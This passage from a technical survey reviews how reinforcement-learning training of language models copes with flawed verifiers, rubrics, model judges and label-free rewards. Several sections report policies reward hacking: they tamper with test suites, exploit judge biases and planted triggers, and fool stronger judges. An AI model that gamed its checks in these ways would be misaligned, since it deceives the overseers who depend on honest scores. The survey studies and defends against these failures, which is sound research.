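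### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried to correct for verifier errors, catch them with a second check, and remove them from the data. They tested these methods on different models and tasks, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust rewards for known error rates | Planted rejection of one format | 31.2% accuracy instead of 20.4% |
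| Adjust rewards for known error rates | Ordinary rule-based checker | 1.2 to 2.8 points gained |
| Second verifier for rejected answers | Ordinary rule-based checker | 2.3 to 2.8 points gained |
| Corrected answer keys | Human errors in database tasks | 5.7 to 12.1 points gained |
| Trusted verifier every tenth step | Planted triggers that cause a plateau | Slower learning, but most of the loss avoided |

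Both reward adjustments in the table use the forward correction. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points for El Mansouri's version with learned reward models. The forward correction fails on answer keys based on the model's own mistakes, and it didn't consistently help with human errors either. On the database tasks, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected keys.

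Changing the training algorithm had similarly limited success. Zhu and Kang tried four other variants of GRPO with half of the answer keys wrong, and none came consistently close to ordinary GRPO with correct keys. *VIMPO* (2026) reports an algorithm that lost less accuracy than GRPO when 25% of rewards were flipped. In this algorithm, the reward reaches the policy indirectly, through a separate estimate of how well an attempt is going, so a single wrong verdict has less influence. This should help more with scattered errors than with an error that recurs every time, because the estimate would learn the recurring error too.

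Using TinyV as a second verifier for rejected answers added 6% to the time for each training step, while a similar combination of rules and a second verifier from Huang and colleagues added 25.7%. Because the second verifier checks only answers that the rules reject, it can't catch a wrong answer that they accept, and it may accept wrong answers that they had correctly rejected. Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV makes this second error.

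Correcting the data was the most effective remedy for wrong answer keys, and it doesn't require an estimate of the error rate. It takes expert time, but a developer can choose which data to correct. Zhang found that 16 attempts per exercise before training were enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites reduced this problem by about half. In *Countdown-Code*, removing example solutions that passed only by tampering stopped models from learning to tamper.

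For exploitable errors, Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a correct verifier on some steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into slower learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. The policies usually kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem. Once every attempt contained the trigger, the flawed verifier accepted them all and no longer influenced training, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. In that case, a developer might do as well with a shorter run that used only the correct verifier.

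Spot checks on accepted answers might be a defense that takes less work. The "python" flaw stopped being worth exploiting when it worked only half the time, so a second check might not have to catch every case. This is a guess, because Egashira and colleagues made the flaw itself unreliable and did not test a second check.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that the original judge had caused. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Wu and Tang instead checked the policy's internal activity for a pattern linked to taking shortcuts and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it. Tampering fell from 99.9% of attempts to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

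Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. No method in their survey had worked against random errors, wrong answer keys and exploitable flaws together.

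## Training experiments with rubrics and model judges

Requests for medical advice, explanations or stories have no single right answer that a program could compare responses with. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge check each response against it. The judge then answers several narrow questions instead of one broad question about overall quality.

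### From a list of criteria to a reward

Training with a rubric works much as it does with an answer key. Before training starts, a person or a language model writes criteria for each prompt. The policy makes a group of attempts, and the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0) for every attempt. If criterion *j* has weight *w* and mark *c*, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

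GRPO then compares the rewards within the group as usual. An answer key is a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the reference.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get medical help right away, 3 for listing warning signs, and 2 for explaining how to take the temperature properly. An attempt that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In a group of four, the rewards might be:

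| Attempt | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Get help, take temperature | 0.7 | +1.41 |
| B | Get help | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | Warning signs, take temperature | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | Warning signs | 0.3 | −1.41 |

B and C tie, even though C never tells the parent to get help.

The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The judge can then rank B above C, and nobody has to choose exact weights. But the developer can't see which criteria produced the score, and the judge may weigh them differently from one answer to the next.

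### What a rubric adds to a judge

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both ways of scoring. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

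For comparison, they trained other policies with a judge that used no rubric and scored each response from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. They trained another policy with the same generic rubric for every prompt. They tested the policies on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

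The policy trained on overall scores from a judge with a rubric did best. It beat the policy whose judge had no rubric or reference answer by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. It did only slightly better than the policy whose judge had a reference answer. Adding up scores for each criterion with fixed weights worked slightly worse than asking the judge for an overall score, and a generic rubric worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

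The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing than the HealthBench result because the answers were scored against an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors might also have scored well on HealthBench.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

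| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with rubric written without a reference | 32.0 |
| Judge with rubric written from a reference | 35.9 |
| Judge with rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference alone added 7.8 points, a rubric written without one added 8.1, and a rubric written from a reference added 12.0. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics made up only part of the 3.9-point difference between the two kinds of rubric. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, and those of five other models led to scores between 31.1 and 32.7.

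In a further comparison, the importance labels and pitfalls did not measurably improve the score. Full rubrics and rubrics without pitfalls both led to a score of 37.2, and rubrics without importance labels led to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

A reference answer may also support only a small part of the rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", which don't exist; the word is apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric added a criterion for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a policy could earn reward for describing an effect that the reference answer doesn't mention.

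Breaking a judgment into criteria can improve training even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist judge that was less accurate on a standard test than specialized reward models but trained better policies.

### Training with references but no rubric

Shi and colleagues, who had found that reference answers made judges more accurate, also used such answers in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40 in total. The model being trained first learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five answers of its own to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs with access to the reference answer. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

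The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. The last three rows show scores for policies that had a second stage of training.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Own judgments without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
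| Own judgments with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, less than half of the second-stage gain. References helped substantially on coding and mathematics, where they are closest to an answer key. On creative tasks they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Showing the judge weaker references from GPT-4o-mini still improved Llama's scores, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. These gains are uneven, so it is hard to say how good a reference has to be.

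References are also useful when a question has a definite answer that can take many forms. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that with rule-based verifiers, adding more free-form questions from different fields could make training worse. They replaced the rules with a seven-billion-parameter model that compares each answer with the reference and gives a probability as the reward instead of a pass or fail. A policy of the same size then beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, by 8.6%. That margin reflects the training as a whole, so it doesn't measure the verifier's contribution.

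Developers can also combine rubrics with rule-based checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which using rule-based rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A policy can earn a high rubric score without giving better answers, either because the judge gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the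 same criteria.

Measured against the panel's majority verdicts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly denied 6.8% on medical answers generated before training. GPT-OSS wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly denied 3.2%. J also depends on the share of criteria the answers met. If they met 30%, J would be about 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS, both high enough for steady learning if errors are random.

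The errors were systematic. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Some of the rise could mean that real improvements were running out, which would leave errors as a larger share of the new credits. But under GPT-4o-mini the policy's HealthBench score also fell after peaking at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Under GPT-OSS the score was still improving at the end.

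The wrong credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Judges marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something merely related to the right topic. In the example of the feverish baby, a judge might treat "fever in young babies can be serious" as telling the parent to get help. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS, but the proportions of the three types were similar for both models.

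Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge gives credit based on what the answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did 69.8% of the time. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

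How soon a policy exploits a judge depends on the judge's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that gives judges known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected to the task took longer to exploit. An auditing agent given no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited a bias.

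A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is harder to exploit, but the exploitation can be harder to detect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges, using a stronger "gold" judge to assess the policies trained with them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but only by producing answers that fooled it, so checking a policy with a stronger judge doesn't always reveal reward hacking. One result was a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat several frontier models on that test, an implausible result for such a small model.

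### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

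The panel also scored the answers on seven-point scales without the rubrics:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria that rewarded answers for including particular content carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the other criteria they satisfied fell slightly. Answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

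This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. No people compared the answers, so the panel's verdicts without a rubric could reflect a preference for short answers, but that preference alone wouldn't explain the lower scores for factual correctness.

The policy trained with GPT-OSS kept improving on HealthBench even though the panel preferred the original model's answers. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76.1% of its weight on inclusion criteria, so it may share the weakness of the rubrics used in training. A gain on HealthBench is therefore weaker evidence of better medical answers than it appears to be.

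### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. On average, the relative rewards stay the same, but they vary randomly from step to step, most of all for attempts whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward less reliably than a generally better answer.

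To see whether this worked, they used GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much to run, to grade answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. If the judges differed only in strictness, the gap between their scores would stay constant. Under ordinary training on medical rubrics, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

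Dropping about half of the criteria slowed this decline but barely changed the peak, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have done about as well without dropout. In science, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. In medicine, the score averaged 30.1% late in training with dropout and 28.2% without it, both below the 31.2% that training without dropout had reached earlier.

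Finding the peak normally requires an expensive second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and a program measures how much less probable the policy would be to produce those answers without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

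Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and dropout removes each with a 50% chance, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was already learning to exploit those criteria.

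### Making credit depend on the answer's content

Fan and Yoon address unearned credit by asking the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest score counts, so an answer that gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content earns 0.1. These scores still depend on the judge, so a smaller model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. The smaller model should do well if that answer contains the necessary facts.

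Their method also addresses some omissions from the rubric. It caps the reward at a score for how well evidence supports the answer as a whole, then reduces it using a quality score, which is lower if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or long-winded. The quality score covers some of the qualities that declined in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. An answer with a rubric score of 0.9, a support score of 0.6 and a quality score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.6 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45.

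Between stages of training, the method rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a revision only if the new wording preserves the original meaning and brings the judge's judgments closer to those of a panel of stronger models.

Revising the rubric's wording and weights contributed more than the evidence checks. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard fell by 3.2 points without the revisions and by 1.2 without the evidence checks. A policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.0, below both the full method (13.0) and ordinary GRPO (10.6).

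The method's largest reported gains are on PubMedQA, where the answer to each question is yes, no or maybe. The method beat ordinary GRPO there by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but it beat the best of three other GRPO variants by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Getting more information from the marks

Adding up points treats attempts B and C as equal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that considers which criteria an answer met as well as how many points they carry. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

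$$P = \Phi(a(z-b))$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when quality matches difficulty. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning as the policy changes. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the marks, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average.

If a rubric has three criteria with equal points, difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a discrimination of 1, an answer that meets the two easier criteria and an answer that meets the two harder ones both earn two thirds of the points. With a standard normal prior on quality, the estimated quality is about 0.34 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second, because failing an easy criterion counts heavily against an answer.

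On average, policies trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than policies trained on summed points. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The model can also select the criteria most worth checking. With half as many checks, the policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with the full rubric.

The method assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful when completeness improves while conciseness and accuracy get worse. Its main measure of success is the share of criteria met, which doesn't capture anything the rubric omits.

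*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate marks with comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of attempts on one criterion at a time, and an attempt's reward is the share of the others it beats. If the judge ranks the attempts consistently, the rewards range from 0 to 1 even when the attempts are close in quality. This keeps reward variance high, but with eight attempts and 13 criteria, each prompt needs 364 comparisons instead of 104 separate marks.

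Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps for stories or every 50 for medical answers. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. The timing comes from a test in which policies trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100.

Pairwise judging mattered most for stories, and introducing criteria gradually mattered most for medical answers. On a fiction test, the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model. This fell to 69.6% without the gradual schedule and 55.7% without pairwise judging. On HealthBench, the full method gained 14.6% and the version without pairwise judging gained 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge looking at a single response can mark "lists all side effects" more easily than "has a clear plot".

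### Rewriting the question

Some questions are too broad for a precise rubric. A good answer to "explain machine learning" could cover many different topics, so any criteria for grading it are either vague or arbitrary. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that when a model was simply asked to narrow such questions, it often referred to guidelines or documents that don't exist. The rubric then tested only whether the policy refused to answer.

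The method starts with answers from four stronger models. It extracts the main points and builds a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points are the correct response. A model then compares a strong answer with one from the policy and writes criteria for what the policy missed. The criteria contain the facts the judge needs. For example, the judge can check "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that statement, but would need scientific knowledge to check "gives an accurate explanation". Finally, the method keeps only questions with a pass rate of 20% to 50%, where marks are fairly informative.

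A Qwen2.5-32B policy trained on 8,000 of these questions scored 76.5 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, up from 71.0 before reinforcement learning. Training with rubrics for the original questions instead lowered the score to 68.6. The policy also improved from 64.5% to 68.8% on a story-reasoning test with an answer key, so its gains don't all depend on a model judge. It got slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions.

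This approach needs stronger models to supply the main points, so it may be less useful for training a frontier model. If developers keep only questions that suit a rubric, the policy also trains on fewer open-ended requests.

### How well the remedies have been tested

The table compares each remedy with training on ordinary rubric rewards. The models and tests differ, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains.

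| Remedy | Test | Gain in points | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout | HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, late in training | 2.0 and 7.0 | Stronger model judge |
| Evidence checks and rubric revision | PubMedQA | 6.0 to 20.4 | Answer key |
| Item response weighting | Criteria met on four datasets | 1.7 | Model judge |
| Rewritten questions and rubrics | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 7.9 | Model judge |
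| Comparisons with gradual criteria | Fiction, win rate against original model | 16.4 | Model judge |

Only Motwani and colleagues had people judge the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. The other story in each pair came from the original model, not from a policy trained on ordinary rubric rewards, so the result is evidence that the training as a whole helped, but not that it works better than other rubric methods.

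Motwani and colleagues also tried their own version of dropout. It raised the win rate against the original model from 57.5% to 65.7% on the fiction test, but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on a second writing test. When they introduced the criteria in three random orders, their own method's win rate on the second test ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. Since the order of the criteria alone can change the win rate that much, a gain of a few points from a single run is weak evidence that one remedy works better than another.

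## Training experiments with other rewards for tasks without an answer key

Even with a rubric, a judge must read every answer, and policies learn to exploit judges. Some researchers have therefore tried rewards that need no judge, and others have trained the judge alongside the policy. These methods differ mainly in how much information about the right answer they use.

### The probability of a reference answer

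Many questions in law, chemistry or business come with a reference answer, but matching programs handle free-form answers badly. VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, skips the comparison. The policy writes only its reasoning. The training program then appends the reference answer and computes how likely the policy was to write exactly that text next. This probability is the reward:

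$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where *x* is the question, *z* is the reasoning, *y\** is the reference answer and π is the policy's probability.

If only one string of text counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from exact matching. Suppose that after a given piece of reasoning, the policy writes the right answer 30% of the time. Exact matching gives a reward of 1 on 30% of tries and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods push the policy in the same direction on average, and that VeriFree's updates vary no more from sample to sample than those from exact matching.

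VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, with a weight equal to the reward. Two earlier methods gave the reference answer full weight after any reasoning. If the reasoning ended in "a total of 7 apples" when the right answer was 6, those methods would teach the policy to reason its way to 7 and then write 6. VeriFree gives this example almost no weight, because 6 is an unlikely continuation of that reasoning.

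The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and compared each answer with the reference.

| Policy | Before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier without running a second model, but the training questions all had reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a longer answer is a product of many token probabilities, so one unexpected word can bring it close to zero.

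*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product of the reference answer's token probabilities with their average. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the policy gets no reward for an answer that was already obvious from the question.

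To test the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people label responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. On the general questions, Gupta and Joshi report that the probability reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a trained verifier and 61% for matching rules (counting ties as half). Policies trained with RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks, against 52.6 for rules and 52.0 for the trained verifier, so much better ranking again produced only a small gain in training. Replacing the averaged probability with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered the score on a set of science problems from 55.4 to 33.5.

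Both methods give too little credit to paraphrases. Suppose the reference answer is "3 hours". One line of reasoning always leads to the right duration, but the policy then writes "180 minutes" 70% of the time and "3 hours" 30% of the time. Another leads to the right duration only half the time, but when it does, the policy always writes "3 hours". VeriFree gives the first a reward of 0.3 and the second 0.5. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as replacing the false positives of a model verifier with the false negatives of exact matching.

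Relying on a single reference answer seems to do little harm in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent answers to each problem, and training on all of them helped only slightly. The harm is probably greater in writing, where a good answer can take many forms. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bonus to RLPR when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. The bonus grows with the gap but disappears once the gap exceeds a tenth of the reference's score. The idea is that two answers that are both likely after the same reasoning probably mean the same thing. This can fail when a policy gives similar probabilities to two contradictory answers.

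DARL averaged 46.5 on seven tests of logic, coding and writing, compared with 37.0 for RLPR. Most of that difference may not come from the bonus. On three of the tests, DARL beat RLPR by an average of 9.8 points, but training DARL without the bonus lowered its score by only 3.5 points.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model without reference answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the policy answer each question 64 times and treat the most common answer as the label. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method is called "test-time" because it trains on the test questions, with the answers removed.

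On the 2024 AIME competition, only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer to a question is 204, and ten attempts give 113 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The label is 113, the most common answer. The two attempts that gave 113 wrongly get a reward, but the other eight get 0, as they should, so eight of the ten rewards are correct. If one of those eight attempts had answered 204, it would wrongly get 0, and seven of the rewards would be correct.

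Every reward is correct when the label is correct, so for 92% of all rewards to be correct, about 87% of the rewards on questions with wrong labels must have been correct. This is plausible because the policy's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts.

A verifier that rejected everything would have scored 100% on the ten attempts above, so the 92% is less reassuring than it seems. GRPO reinforces the attempts with higher rewards. Here the two attempts that answered 113 have an advantage of +2.0 and the rest have −0.5, so the update makes that wrong answer more likely. Any useful learning has to come from questions where the vote is right, and from habits that carry over to questions where it is wrong.

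Scores still rose substantially. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, though Gupta and Joshi warn that this model may have seen the problems before. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on the same test and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The trained models also did better with one attempt than the original models did by voting, which is possible because the labels improve along with the policy. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

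Other methods reward confidence, for example by giving a higher score when the policy's next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few options. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that confidence and voting rewards both sharpen the policy's existing preferences. If a policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a majority vote among 64 attempts will pick the wrong answer more than nine times in ten. Rewarding the wrong answer makes it more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle.

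In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such reward. Gupta and Joshi report that on full-sized training sets, even the most stable runs collapsed within about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues found that the timing of collapse depended much more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict, with little computation, how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on small sets didn't cause collapse, even when the model initially preferred the wrong answer to every question.

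Majority-vote training can do damage that average accuracy doesn't show. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models trained this way stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* predicts this kind of trade-off.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that keeping the full distribution of answers would preserve information that is lost when they are reduced to a single label. But the distribution still comes from the policy, so it can't be used to detect a mistake that most attempts share.

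### Adding a few outside checks

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose which answer to check. If a prover can confirm that answer in Lean, the attempts that gave it get a reward of 1. This takes one proof check per question instead of one for every different answer.

A failed check is harder to handle because the answer may be wrong, or the translation into Lean or the proof search may have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every attempt a reward of zero would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. JURY-RL instead compares the minority answers with each other. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and Lean can't confirm 12. Under the paper's formula, each 15 gets about +0.11, the 9 gets −0.20, and each 12 gets a penalty close to zero.

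The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote with proof check | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

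About one in six answers accepted by the proof check mentioned earlier were wrong, yet it closed nearly all of the gap between voting and true answers as rewards. It accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. The judge accepted 96.1%, but about a quarter of all the answers it accepted were wrong.

Chen and colleagues got a puzzling result when they rewarded the majority answer whenever the proof check failed. This should be equivalent to plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns the reward whether or not Lean confirms it. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 this way and 41.4 with plain voting. A difference in implementation or between individual runs seems a more likely cause than the one Chen and colleagues give, which is that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. If runs vary this much, the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

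Providing true answers to some of the problems can also stabilize training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in advance which problems are most worth labeling and use majority votes for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were chosen this way, but not when they were chosen at random. That would make sense if many labels for randomly chosen problems only confirm a majority vote that was already right.

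Even an unreliable check can help if it only changes how much each answer counts in the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a verifier with tools gave extra weight to the answers it accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct, but the weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made results worse, because wrong rejections then removed good answers from the vote.

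No one can yet reliably predict when a majority vote will be good enough to train on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the lack of a formal framework for this an obstacle to designing better methods.

### Training a verifier for proofs

Voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely have the same text. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to find the flaws in a proof and then uses it to reward another model for writing proofs.

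A verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts could earn full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it invented the flaws it reported. DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", in which a second model checks whether the reported flaws are real. The proof writer also learns to look for problems in its own work and fix them before submitting it.

As the proof-writing model improves, its mistakes become harder for the verifier to find. DeepSeek therefore uses more computing power to check the new proofs and label them automatically, then trains the verifier on those labels. The two models then improve in turn without new human labels. The resulting system did well on competition mathematics.

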